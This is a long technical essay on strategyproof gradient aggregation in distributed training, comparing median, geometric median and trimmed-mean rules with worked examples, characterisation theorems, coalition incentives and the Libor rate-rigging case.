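Suppose six workers form three buckets of two. One worker has a true value of 4 and shares a bucket with a worker who reports 0, and the other two buckets average 1 and 5. If the first worker reports truthfully, their bucket averages 2, which is also the median of the three averages. Reporting 8 instead raises both the bucket average and the median to 4, the worker's true value (own calculation). The random shuffle hides which reports share a bucket, but it doesn't protect the server from a worker whose true value is above every result that worker could bring about. Such a worker never does worse by reporting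 a higher value, whatever the shuffle.

Mixing has the same weakness. If the server expects one Byzantine worker among three and the reports are 0, 4 and 10, it averages each report with its nearest neighbour and gets 2, 2 and 7, so the median is 2. If the worker with a true value of 4 reports 4.9 instead, the median rises to 2.45, which is closer to 4 (own calculation). A designer who adds either step to make the median more accurate on uneven data therefore gives up strategyproofness.

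### The geometric median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain from lying as a ratio when a rule is not strategyproof. A rule is α-strategyproof if, whatever the others report, telling the truth gives a result at most 1 + α times as far from the worker's true vector as the best lie would. Ordinary strategyproofness is the case α = 0, and α = 0.15 means the distance is at most 15 percent greater with the truth than with the best lie. No finite α works for the mean or the trimmed mean, because a lie can reduce the distance to zero when the truth doesn't.

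The geometric median isn't strategyproof either, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues show why by treating it as a balance of forces. Each report pulls the result towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is, and the geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel. They use this to construct a case with three reports, illustrated here with added numbers (own calculation). One worker reports (0, 0), and another reports a point so far to the right that its pull is always horizontal. The third worker's true vector is (0, 3.46). Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, so if the third worker reports truthfully, the result is (1, 1.73), at a distance of 2 from its true vector. If it reports (1, 3.46) instead, the result moves to (1.5, 2.60), at a distance of 1.73. Truthful reporting therefore leaves the result 15 percent farther from the worker's true vector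 than this misreport does.

The ratio can be much larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no finite α holds for the geometric median in general, even when the reports don't all lie on one line. In their construction, there are many other vectors and they lie nearly on a line, so the strategic worker's menu is approximately a very flat ellipsoid. A truthful report puts the result on the edge of the ellipsoid, but not at the point nearest to the true vector. The flatter the ellipsoid, the more the worker can gain by misreporting.

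They add that a large gain requires the true vector to be in a very precise position, so strong incentives should be rare in practice. They also see a risk of escalation. A strategic worker does best by reporting a vector closer to the directions in which the others already differ most. If every worker does this, the reports become even flatter, which strengthens the incentive to misreport.

A limit does exist when there are many workers whose vectors are independent draws from one smooth distribution. It depends on the Hessian H of the average distance to the reports, which measures how sharply that average curves in each direction at the geometric median. With high probability, the geometric median is then α-strategyproof up to a small error, where α is the skewness of H:

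α = the largest value of |Hu| / (uᵀHu) − 1 over all vectors u of length 1.

If H curves equally in all directions, α is zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that α lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1, where Λ is the ratio of H's largest to smallest curvature, and that α equals the lower bound in two dimensions. I infer from Kantorovich's inequality that it equals the lower bound in every dimension. A ratio of 4 then gives α = 0.25, and a ratio of 100 gives about 4. The theorem requires at least five dimensions, which any real model has. It also requires enough workers for the limit to apply, but doesn't give a minimum number that a designer could check.

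Under the geometric median, a worker has a stronger incentive to lie if it cares most about the directions in which reports already differ. With a curvature ratio of 9, α is 0.67 for a worker that weights two coordinates equally, and 3.56 for a worker that gives three times the weight to the coordinate in which the others differ most (own calculation from the theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues). The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof for such a worker. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the space before taking the geometric median, but they leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to compute it.

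The experiment used 500,000 two-dimensional vectors drawn from a normal distribution with variances c and 1/c in the two coordinates. It added 5,000 strategic voters who shared one target, which gave them about 1 percent of the voting power. The target was chosen by a rule of thumb for vulnerability, and the best lie was found by searching a grid of possible reports, so the true maximum gain could be higher. The gain increased as the distribution became more stretched, which matches the theory. The strategic voters acted as one, so the result applies best to a single worker among about a hundred, or to a coalition with the same share.

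El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the coordinate-wise median prevents lies better than the geometric median does. (Farhadkhani and colleagues recount that, in two dimensions, generalised versions of the coordinate-wise median are the only strategyproof rules that are continuous and treat all participants alike.) But unlike the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median does not always return a weighted average of the reports. If three workers report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), while the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the server would not update the model.

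### Libor, a trimmed mean with strategic reporters

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was an interest-rate benchmark that determined payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow. Until February 2011, the US dollar panel had 16 banks, and the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight, which is a trimmed mean with m = 16 and b = 4.

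*Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, fined Barclays £59.5 million, documents what happened inside one of these banks. Between January 2005 and May 2009, traders whose profits depended on the benchmark made at least 173 requests for particular US dollar submissions. The regulator compared 111 requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. The traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro.

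The lies were usually small. One employee who made the submissions adjusted them by one or two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In March 2006 another said he would submit 4.90 percent instead of the 4.91 he should have submitted. If his figure was among the eight that were averaged, it lowered the benchmark by an eighth of a basis point. One trader had about 80 billion dollars of contracts that depended on that day's three-month rate, so the change would have been worth roughly 250,000 dollars (own calculation). The regulator found a risk that such submissions would manipulate the published rates, but it did not estimate how far the rates moved.

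Some traders asked for a submission so extreme that the administrator would exclude it from the average. Such a report could still move the average, because it affects which others count. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, call it a common misconception that a single bank can't influence a trimmed mean. They use the Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012, when seven banks reported and the administrator dropped one report from each end. If the lowest bank had matched the highest instead, the administrator would have dropped a report of 3.99 percent and counted one of 4.03, raising the average of the five remaining reports by 0.8 basis points.

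A median would not have removed the traders' incentive to misreport. The clipping proof doesn't apply directly, because the traders wanted the benchmark as high or as low as possible, rather than close to their bank's true borrowing rate. Simon, Merel and colleagues (2013) model this in *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design* by giving each bank a bias that reflects its portfolio, separate from its private information about the market. A bank that wants the lowest possible rate will report a low one under a median too. The median can only narrow the range of benchmark values the bank can produce by changing its report.

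Eisl and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the daily submissions between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day, they raised the lowest submission to the level of the highest and recalculated the benchmark. For one bank, this measures the full width of the menu facing the lowest reporter. Under the trimmed mean it averaged 1.13 basis points for the Australian dollar rate (seven or eight banks), 0.45 for the US dollar rate (16 to 18 banks) and 0.17 for Euribor (at least 37 banks). With a median, the Euribor figure would have been 0.08. When two or three banks act together, the average effects in basis points are as follows:

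| Banks that change their report | US dollar Libor, trimmed mean | US dollar Libor, median | Euribor, trimmed mean | Euribor, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The median reduces the effect by between a quarter and a half. The two menus would be almost equally wide if reports were normally distributed, so the banks' submissions were probably more tightly clustered in the middle than a normal distribution (own inference). A designer can't assume gradients cluster the same way. The median also needs a large enough panel. When three of the seven or eight banks in the Australian dollar panel acted together, the median was the easiest rule to move and the untrimmed mean was the hardest.

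The effects grew when the banks' reports were more spread out. For three banks under the trimmed mean, the average effect on the US dollar rate rose from 0.16 basis points before July 2007 to 2.15 during the financial crisis. These estimates of what banks could have done take the historical submissions as given, although some were already false and the banks might have reported differently under a median.

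The reports alone would probably not have exposed the manipulation. Eisl and colleagues found that banks moved up and down the ranking so often from day to day that an individual false submission was virtually impossible to identify. The evidence against Barclays came largely from emails, instant messages and phone calls.

Barclays also had a reason to lie that was unrelated to the benchmark's value. The administrator published every bank's submission, and during the financial crisis journalists took a high figure as a sign that a bank was in trouble. The Financial Services Authority found that between September 2007 and May 2009, managers told staff to lower the submissions so that Barclays would not stand out. No aggregation rule can remove this incentive, because the benefit comes from the published report, not from its effect on the result. A server that combines gradients can avoid this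 incentive by not publishing who reported what.

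## What a truthful rule must look like and what it costs

The coordinate-wise median gives a single self-interested worker no reason to lie, but it can be far from the average gradient. More than forty years of theoretical results on truthful rules suggest that finding another rule that is just as truthful and stays closer to the average is unlikely. Each result depends on an assumption about what the participants want.

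### From one coordinate to several

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered a group that must choose one number when its members have single-peaked preferences. Each member has a favourite value, called the peak, and on either side of the peak prefers values closer to it. These preferences needn't be symmetric, so a member with a peak of 5 may prefer 9 to 4. Members report only their peaks. Moulin proved that a strategyproof rule that is efficient and treats all members alike must be a generalised median. A rule is efficient if no other result would be better for some members and worse for none. A generalised median of m reports is the median of those reports and m − 1 phantom reports, which are numbers the designer fixes in advance.

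With five workers there are four phantoms. If two are lower than any possible report and two are higher, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. Moving phantoms from one end to the other gives the second-smallest report, the fourth-smallest or any other fixed rank. If all four phantoms are 0, the result is the report closest to zero when all five workers agree on the sign, and 0 otherwise (own calculation). *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) links this description to a later one by Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, based on winning coalitions. For the ordinary median, the winning coalitions are the majorities, since the median is at least 3 exactly when most workers report 3 or more.

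A generalised median always returns one of the reports or one of the phantoms. An average of several reports is usually neither, so a rule that averages even two of them fails Moulin's test.

Border and Jordan extended the result to several coordinates in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (working paper 1981, journal version 1983). They assumed separable preferences, which means that a worker's preference between two values in one coordinate doesn't depend on the other coordinates. They also replaced efficiency with unanimity, which requires the rule to return the workers' ideal point if they all have the same one. A strategyproof rule must then treat each coordinate separately and use only the workers' ideal points. It must also be uncompromising in each coordinate, meaning that a worker whose value is above the result can't change the result by reporting any other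 value above it, and the same holds below.

Border and Jordan also proved that a differentiable rule of this type must either be constant or always return one particular worker's ideal point (a dictatorial rule). Smoothing the median so that it responds gradually to every report therefore makes it manipulable.

Their result on non-separable preferences is a bigger problem for training. If workers may have quadratic preferences in which the coordinates interact, even slightly, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorial. A loss function is approximately quadratic near its minimum, and its parameters almost always interact. No other reasonable rule would therefore solve the problem in the earlier example of a worker who minimises a² + ab + b². If all workers had the same interactions and the server knew them, it could change coordinates so that each worker cared only about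 ordinary distance, and take the median there (own inference). But workers with different data generally have different interactions.

### Workers who care only about distance

*Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (Kim and Roush, 1984) proved that, in the plane, generalised coordinate-wise medians are the only continuous, strategyproof rules that treat workers alike when workers care only about Euclidean distance. The medians can be taken in a coordinate system other than the original one.

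Euclidean distance doesn't favour any axes, so it is surprising that axes appear in the description of truthful rules. As Jia explains, separable preferences allow two workers with the same ideal point to weight the coordinates differently, and earlier proofs used this variation to study the coordinates one at a time. That method isn't available when workers care only about distance, because two workers with the same ideal point then have identical preferences.

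Jia's 2026 preprint covers any number of dimensions, for three or more workers. It concerns deterministic rules that are strategyproof for workers who care about distance and that meet four further conditions:

- **Anonymity.** The result depends on the reports but not on who sent them. A server that gives larger hospitals more weight violates this condition.
- **Unanimity.** If all workers report the same vector, the rule returns it. A rule that returns only the majority's sign in each coordinate, as +1 or −1, violates unanimity, although it is strategyproof for workers who care about distance (own inference).
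- **Translation equivariance.** Adding the same vector to every report adds that vector to the result.
- **Bounded individual influence.** With the other reports fixed, one worker can move the result only within a bounded region. The average violates this condition, and so does the rule that picks the smallest report.

Jia proves that any such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes, an orthonormal frame. On each axis it picks the report with a fixed rank, which may differ between axes but can't be the smallest or the largest. Every rule of this form also meets the conditions. With three workers the only possible rank is the middle one, so the rule must take the median on each axis, and only the direction of the axes can vary.

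Translation equivariance is the easiest condition to dispute for gradients, because a zero gradient is special in that it leaves the model unchanged. The condition makes sense when a group chooses a location on a map with no special point. In an example from Jia, the server adds two zeros to five reports and takes the median. For the reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the result is 2. Subtracting 3 from each report gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the result is 0, whereas equivariance requires −1. This rule is strategyproof and meets the other conditions, so a designer who wants cautious updates can add phantoms at zero, although the theorem does not cover such rules.

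### How the proof works

The proof studies the workers' menus and has five main steps.

1. Jia first shows that a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is continuous, so small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the result. It follows that each menu is convex and that the rule returns the point on the menu nearest to the worker's report.
2. Next, Jia fixes all reports but two. There is exactly one point that becomes the result whenever one of the two free workers reports it, whatever the other does. If five workers use the median and three of them report 2, 3 and 4, this point is 3 (own calculation). As the fixed reports vary, these points define a smaller strategyproof rule for m − 2 workers.
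3. By varying three reports at a time, Jia shows that the original rule acts as a coordinate-wise median on each menu of the smaller rule. Reports from outside the menu rule out slanted edges, so every menu is a box with perpendicular sides.
4. The boxes could still have different axes. An induction on the number of workers and dimensions shows that they all share one set, and that the smaller rule picks a fixed rank on each axis.
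5. Finally, Jia recovers the original rule, whose rank on each axis is one higher than that of the smaller rule. In the example, the smaller rule picks the second of three reports and the original picks the third of five.

The paper is new and more than 50 pages long, so few people can have checked it thoroughly. Jia discloses that the suggestion to study step 3 in the language of median algebra, a branch of mathematics, came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Jia also reports using ChatGPT to help formalise, organise and check the proof of a later result about large groups, and to help with literature searches, language revision and writing proofs. Jia reports having reviewed all the mathematics and takes full responsibility for it.

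The clipping argument in the previous section already shows that the median is truthful. The new proof is needed only for the claim that no very different rule would work. In the plane, this claim is consistent with Kim and Roush's earlier result.

### Which training rules the theorem excludes

The trimmed mean with b of at least 1 is anonymous, respects unanimity, moves with the reports and limits each worker's influence. By Jia's theorem, it can be strategyproof only if it picks a single rank, so trimming must leave one value. This happens when the number of workers is odd and b is as large as possible, which makes the trimmed mean the median. The previous section showed directly that a worker can manipulate the trimmed mean. The theorem also implies that no other way of averaging the central reports would prevent this without giving up one of the conditions.

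Step 1 of the proof is enough to show that Krum can't be strategyproof, because Krum respects unanimity but its output can jump from one report to another after a tiny change. The same holds for a filter that excludes a worker once its report crosses a threshold, if the result jumps at that point (own inference).

The theorem also excludes every rule that treats all directions alike. Under such a rule, rotating all the reports rotates the result in the same way, which is generally not true of a rule with fixed axes. The geometric median treats all directions alike, so a worker can manipulate it because of this symmetry, not because of its particular formula. A designer who wants truthful reports must choose axes, and the obvious choice is one axis per model parameter.

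### Random axes

Jia's theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. A server could draw random axes each round, take the median along them and rotate the result back. This rule treats all directions alike on average. Song notes that it is strategyproof because each set of axes gives a strategyproof rule and the draw is independent of the reports. The server doesn't have to keep the axes secret, since a worker who knows them still does best by telling the truth.

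The guarantee fails if the reports can influence the draw. Suppose the server computes its random seed from the reports so that anyone can verify it later, and three workers have the true vectors (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3). As in the earlier example, taking medians along the ordinary axes gives (1, 1), and taking them along axes turned by 45 degrees gives (1.5, 1.5). The third worker's true vector is 2 units from the first result but only 1.58 from the second (own calculation). The worker can therefore change the last decimal places of its report until the seed produces axes close to 45 degrees. A similar problem arises if the server chooses the axes along which the current reports vary most, because each report can affect their direction. The server should fix the seed before any reports arrive, or use a source of randomness that the workers can't influence.

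Rotation also stops the median from being truthful for a worker who cares more about some parameters than others, because unequal weights on the original parameters become interactions between the new coordinates (own inference). It can also take a lot of computation, since a general rotation matrix for a million parameters has 10¹² entries, although a server could rotate small blocks of parameters separately.

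### The cost in total distance

Economists and computer scientists usually measure the loss from requiring truthfulness by the total distance from the workers' true vectors to the result. The approximation ratio is the worst-case ratio of this total to the smallest total that any point could achieve. The geometric median always achieves the smallest total for the vectors it receives, but workers can sometimes benefit by misreporting theirs.

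For the coordinate-wise median, the best known bound for d dimensions was √d, which would allow a ratio of 1,000 for a million parameters. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, replaced it with a constant that holds in every dimension:

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55.

The proof places the median at the origin, so that in each coordinate half of the reports are on either side. The next step is to find the arrangement of reports that most favors a given alternative point over the median. Examples with ratios approaching 1.55 as the dimension grows show that no smaller bound holds for all dimensions. The exact ratio is √2, or about 1.41, in the plane and 1 in one dimension.

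In a small example from Jia, four workers report (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If the server takes the lower of the two middle values in each coordinate, the median is (0, 0, 0), and its total distance from the four reports is 7.73. The total from (1, 1, 1) would be 5.20, so the median's total is 1.49 times as large.

Jia also proves that with three or more workers, no anonymous strategyproof rule has a lower approximation ratio than the coordinate-wise median. The result covers rules without translation equivariance or bounded influence, because Jia shows that any better rule could be turned into one that has both. Such a rule would have to pick the report at a fixed rank on each axis, so it remains only to compare the median with other ranks. Reversing an axis turns the third-smallest report, for example, into the third-largest. The median always lies between the two, and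 total distance is a convex function, so the median's total distance can't be greater than both of theirs.

A small group can do better if the server gives up anonymity. With four workers, the server can designate one in advance and count its report twice when taking the median. This rule is still strategyproof, and its ratio is √2 in two or more dimensions, compared with at least 1.49 for the ordinary median in three or more. It withstands one malicious worker, even the designated one, because the two copies of its report are a minority of the five values (own inference). This could be a reasonable option for a consortium of four hospitals if they can agree on whom to designate. Jia proves that this kind of advantage disappears as the number of workers grows.

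Choosing the axes at random also reduces the ratio. In the plane, the expected total distance is then at most 4/π (about 1.27) times the minimum, a result Song credits to Barak.

### The cost in distance from the mean

Training does not try to minimise total distance, so a ratio of 1.55 may understate how much a truthful rule loses. As the first section explained, the goal is usually to lower the average loss, so the server's target is the mean gradient. In one coordinate, the median always minimises total distance but can be far from the mean.

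How far can be worked out in three steps. Let X be the report of a worker chosen at random, with mean μ, median M and standard deviation σ. Then

|μ − M| = |average of (X − M)| ≤ average of |X − M| ≤ average of |X − μ| ≤ σ.

The first inequality holds because positive and negative deviations can cancel on the left but not on the right. The second holds because the median minimizes the average distance to the reports. The third holds because the average absolute value of a set of numbers is never larger than their root mean square. So the mean and median differ by at most one standard deviation in each coordinate.

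The gap can come close to this limit. Suppose a share p of the workers, less than half, report 1 and the rest report 0. The median is 0 and the mean is p (own calculation):

| Share reporting 1 | Gap between mean and median | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 49% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

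The gaps in the table don't depend on the number of workers. If 2 of 10 workers report 1, the gap is 0.2, and it is still 0.2 if 2,000 of 10,000 do. Adding workers reduces random error but not this gap. More data per worker doesn't necessarily help either. The bias in Yin and colleagues' theorem shrinks as each worker gets more data because all their workers draw from the same distribution. Here the workers' distributions differ, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

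Summing over all coordinates, the median's squared distance from the mean gradient is at most the sum of the variances. The total squared distance from the reports to the median is therefore at most twice the minimum, which the mean achieves. Choosing the axes at random doesn't lower this limit. If 49 percent of the workers report one vector and 51 percent another, the larger group determines the median on every axis, however the server rotates them (own inference).

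The four clients from the first section show the effect on a model. When all four report honestly, training under averaging settles at x = 1.25, with an average loss of 2.47. If the server instead uses the lower of the two middle values, training settles at x = 1 with an average loss of 2.56, slightly better than the 2.62 that results when client 1 triples its gradient under averaging. If it uses the upper middle value, training settles at x = 0.5 with an average loss of 3.31, worse than with client 1's lie (own calculation). The two middle values are equally truthful choices in a single round, so the approximation ratio gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

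### When the median leaves the workers' triangle

The coordinate-wise median can lie outside the convex hull of the reports, the set of all their weighted averages. In the previous section's example, the reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle, and their median, (0, 0, 0), lies outside it. The mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is 0.82 from each worker's vector, while the median is 1 away, so all three workers would prefer the mean (own calculation).

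This inefficiency isn't unique to the median. Kim and Roush show that in three or more dimensions, no continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is always efficient. Moving the result to the nearest point of the triangle would restore efficiency, but the modified rule couldn't be strategyproof, because it would still meet Jia's four further conditions without picking fixed ranks (own inference).

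A small step against (1, 1, 1) would lower all three workers' losses, but the combined gradient is zero, so the server takes no step. The result is worse if the gradients are slightly different and the workers truthfully report (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1). The median is then (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), so the server raises all three parameters. To first order, a step with learning rate η increases every worker's loss by 0.08η, whereas a step against the mean would reduce every worker's loss by 0.21η (own calculation).

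This matters most when different workers have large entries in different coordinates, as can happen in language models. Many of these models store a separate list of parameters for each word or word fragment, and in some designs a worker's gradient for that list is zero unless the fragment occurs in its batch of text. Suppose there are 101 workers and each batch has a 40 percent chance of containing a given fragment. Even if all the non-zero gradients for one of the fragment's parameters have the same sign, the median is zero in about 98 percent of rounds. If the chance is 10 percent, the median is practically always zero (own calculation). The model would therefore learn common fragments but learn very little about rare ones.

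The problem is minor when the workers' gradients share a large component. If we add 10 to every entry in the first example, the median becomes (10, 10, 10) and the mean (10.33, 10.33, 10.33). The median is still outside the triangle, but the error is about 3 percent of the mean's length. The median is guaranteed to point within 90 degrees of the mean gradient if the square root of the summed variances is smaller than the mean gradient's length. In the first example, before the shift, these two quantities are 0.82 and 0.58, so the condition fails. A designer can measure both on honest test workers, including late in training.

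## Checking coalitions and training over many rounds

The proof that the median is truthful assumes that one worker lies alone and cares only about the current round's combined gradient. In practice, two hospitals may coordinate, one company may register under several names, and most participants care about the final model. If either assumption fails, workers can gain by lying.

### Two workers who trade favours

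A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that all its members gain. The coordinate-wise median is not group strategyproof with five workers and two coordinates. In the example below, the median of the true vectors is (0, 0). If workers 1 and 2 each change one entry, the median becomes (0.5, 0.5) (own calculation).

| Worker | True vector | Report | Distance if all are truthful | Distance after the lie |
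|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 |

Worker 1 wants the first coordinate to be higher, but its report there is already above the median, so raising it further has no effect. Worker 2 can raise the first coordinate by reporting 0.5 instead of its own value of 0. Worker 1 does the same for worker 2 in the second coordinate. The result moves half a unit away from each worker's preferred value in the coordinate where it already matched, and half a unit closer in the coordinate where it was a full unit away.

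Such a trade needs at least two coordinates. With one coordinate, a coalition can raise the median only if some member whose true value is at or below the median reports a value above it. This moves the median further from that member's true value, so the members can't all gain. In *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, Sui and Boutilier (2015) note that the median is therefore group strategyproof in one dimension but not in several. They also prove that members gain nothing by changing a coordinate in which they are all on the same side of the truthful result.

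The definition assumes that members can't compensate each other. With the reports 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the worker at 2 can raise the median from 3 to 4 by reporting 10. If each worker's loss is its squared distance from the result, this raises the loss of the worker at 2 by 3 and lowers the loss of the worker at 10 by 13 (own calculation). A side payment between 3 and 13 from the worker at 10 to the worker at 2 would therefore leave both better off, even with one coordinate.

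Coalitions are also fragile, because each member does better by breaking the agreement. If worker 2 keeps the agreement and worker 1 reports truthfully, the result is (0.5, 0), only 0.5 from worker 1's true vector. If both report truthfully, the result returns to (0, 0). Nothing enforces the agreement in a single round, but training repeats the situation hundreds of times, and each worker can infer the combined gradient from the new model. Cheating is easy to detect in this example, so the threat of ending the agreement may be enough to sustain it (own inference).

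### Why another rule would not help

A different rule can't solve the problem without giving one worker complete control. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) proves that with two or more coordinates, every deterministic rule that is group strategyproof and respects unanimity always returns the report of one fixed worker. The theorem holds when workers care about Euclidean distance, and for many other distance measures.

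If all workers prefer some point to the result, they can all report that point, and a unanimous rule must return it. A group strategyproof rule must therefore never return a point when all workers prefer another. With two workers, this confines the result to the line segment between their reports. The proof then shows that one of the two must be a dictator, and extends this to more workers by combining them into two blocks.

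To resist coalitions, a rule must never pass over a point that is better for every worker, but meeting this condition is not enough. The ordinary median meets it with two coordinates and an odd number of workers. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a proof that, in the plane, this median is the only efficient strategyproof rule that treats workers alike. In the five-worker example, no point is better than (0, 0) for every worker, because (0, 0) is worker 4's ideal point. Workers 1 and 2 can still gain as a coalition, at the expense of workers 3 and 4.

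Randomness helps only a little. Tang and colleagues prove that a randomised rule that is group strategyproof, respects unanimity and moves with the reports must always choose a point between the reports of two fixed workers. Total distance can be far above the minimum under either a dictator or a randomised rule of this kind. A dictator's choice can have m − 1 times the smallest possible total distance, or 100 times with 101 workers, whereas the median has at most about 1.55 times the smallest. For most designers, it makes more sense to accept that coalitions can gain and to estimate how much.

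### How much a coalition gains

The absolute gain has no limit. In Sui and Boutilier's example, applied to the median, half the workers are at (a, 0) and half at (0, a). If the server takes the lower of the two middle values, the result is (0, 0). If all workers report (a/2, a/2) instead, the result moves 0.29a closer to each worker's true vector, and a can be arbitrarily large. The relative gain is 29 percent for any a, the same as for workers 1 and 2 above.

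Sui and Boutilier also give a limit on how much coalition members can gain for any particular set of reports. Each member's true vector is the center of a ball whose surface passes through the truthful result. A lie that makes every member better off must move the result inside all of these balls. For workers 1 and 2, this caps each worker's gain at 0.59 (own calculation), twice what each obtains.

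They then measured gains on voting data from the 2002 Irish general election. They used the ballots of 3,800 voters to estimate each voter's position in a two-dimensional political space, then applied the median to random samples. For coalitions of two, as the number of honest voters grew, the share of samples in which some coalition could gain rose from 9.7 to 100 percent, while the average gain of the most successful coalition fell from 6.2 to 0.33 percent of its members' distance from the result. These figures assume that the right partners find each other and know all the other reports.

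Models have far more than two dimensions, so suppose instead that there are very many coordinates, and that the workers' gradients are independent and normally distributed in each. Two workers among 101 could agree that wherever they are on opposite sides of the median, the one closer to it reports a value on the other's side. This would bring the aggregate about 0.4 percent closer to each worker's true gradient. If ten workers among 100 moved every coordinate as close to their own average as they could, each would gain about 2 percent (own calculation). More coordinates don't increase the average gain, but they make it almost certain that any two workers can both gain by colluding. Since the gains are small among about 100 workers, the danger is greatest when there are few workers, as in the five-worker example above.

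### One party with several identities

Coalition members who all want the same result have no concessions to trade with each other, so the coalition can be treated as one party that sends several reports. In each coordinate, reporting the party's true value under every name brings the median as close to that value as any combination of reports can (own derivation, by the same clipping argument as for one worker).

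But the extra identities themselves help the party. Suppose the other four workers report 0, 2, 3 and 10, and the party's true value is 4. With one identity, the party can move the median anywhere from 2 to 3, and reporting 4 truthfully gives 3. With three identities, there are seven reports, and the party can move the median anywhere from 0 to 10. If it reports 4 three times, the median is 4, which is the result it wants (own calculation). In general, if the total number of reports is odd, k identities let a party move the median across k of the gaps between the others' reports instead of one. A party with more identities than all the other workers combined can set the median to any value.

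A party needs far fewer identities to control a trimmed mean than a median. If it has b + 1 identities, it can send b + 1 enormous values, and the server drops only b of them. With 100 other workers and b = 10, eleven identities are enough to move the result without limit.

A party can have extra identities without committing fraud. A hospital group with three sites could reasonably take part as one worker or as three, and it would have more influence as three. The server can settle this by fixing each party's weight in advance. The weights can be unequal and still compatible with truthfulness, as in Jia's rule for four workers, which counts one designated report twice, but a party must not be able to raise its own weight by registering again. If anyone can join a training run without approval, the server has no direct way to enforce this, and we can then conclude little about individual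 people or companies from a proof about individual workers.

### Caring about the final model, with one parameter

So far each worker has wanted the combined gradient to be close to its own, but a worker that wants a good model may prefer a different one. Suppose the model has one parameter, currently 10, and three workers want it to be 0, 1 and 5. Each worker's gradient is the current value minus its target, so the gradients are 10, 9 and 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, truthful reports give a median of 9 and move the parameter to 9.1. If the worker with target 1 reports 10 or more, the median is 10 and the parameter moves to 9.0, which is closer to that worker's target (own calculation).

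The one-round proof still holds, since the lie moves the combined gradient further from the worker's own gradient. But at this stage the worker wants a much bigger step, and a combined gradient of 90 would bring the parameter to the worker's target in one step. The other two workers also want the parameter to fall a long way, so this lie doesn't harm them.

The benefit is temporary if training continues. With truthful reports, training settles at 1, the median of the three targets, where the median gradient is zero. This is already the best outcome for the worker with target 1. The worker with target 5 can't raise the settling point, because whenever the parameter is above 1, the other two workers have positive gradients. The median is then positive whatever the third worker reports, and the server lowers the parameter.

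The argument holds for any odd number of workers whose losses are convex with a single minimum, provided the gradients are exact and the steps are small (own derivation). Let T be the median of the workers' targets. Workers with targets at or below T are a majority, and they all have positive gradients at any point above T, so the median gradient there is positive too. A worker with a target above T therefore can't keep the model above T, even if it changes its lie every round. By the same reasoning, a worker with a target below T can't keep the model below T.

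When the server averaged gradients in Chakarov and colleagues' four-client example, client 1 pulled the final model from 1.25 to 0.94 by tripling its gradient. If the server instead takes the lower of the two middle gradients, which is the second-smallest, training settles at 1 and client 1 can't pull the model any lower. At any point below 1, clients 2 and 3 both have negative gradients, so the second-smallest gradient is negative and the server raises the parameter.

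A trimmed mean that averages several values doesn't give this protection. If five workers have the targets 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and the server trims one value from each end, training settles at 3. If the worker with target 4 instead acts in every round as if its target were 7, training settles at 4, that worker's true target (own calculation).

Real training also stops at some point, often when the budget runs out. In the three-worker example, the parameter reaches 4.14 after ten rounds if all workers report truthfully, and 3.49 if the worker with target 1 exaggerates in every round. Exaggerating to move the parameter faster can therefore leave the final model closer to that worker's target.

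### With two parameters, the resting point can move

With two parameters that interact, a worker can profit from lying even if training never stops. Suppose each worker has the loss

½(x − t)ᵀH(x − t),

where x is the model, t is the worker's target, and H is the inverse of the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1). The matrix H measures curvature, and it is the same for all workers. Its off-diagonal entries are about 2.2, so a change in one parameter also changes the gradient in the other.

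A worker's gradient is Hx − Ht. All workers share the term Hx, so the median of their gradients is Hx minus the coordinate-wise median of the vectors Ht. Training rests when this difference is zero, that is, where

Hx = coordinate-wise median of the vectors Ht.

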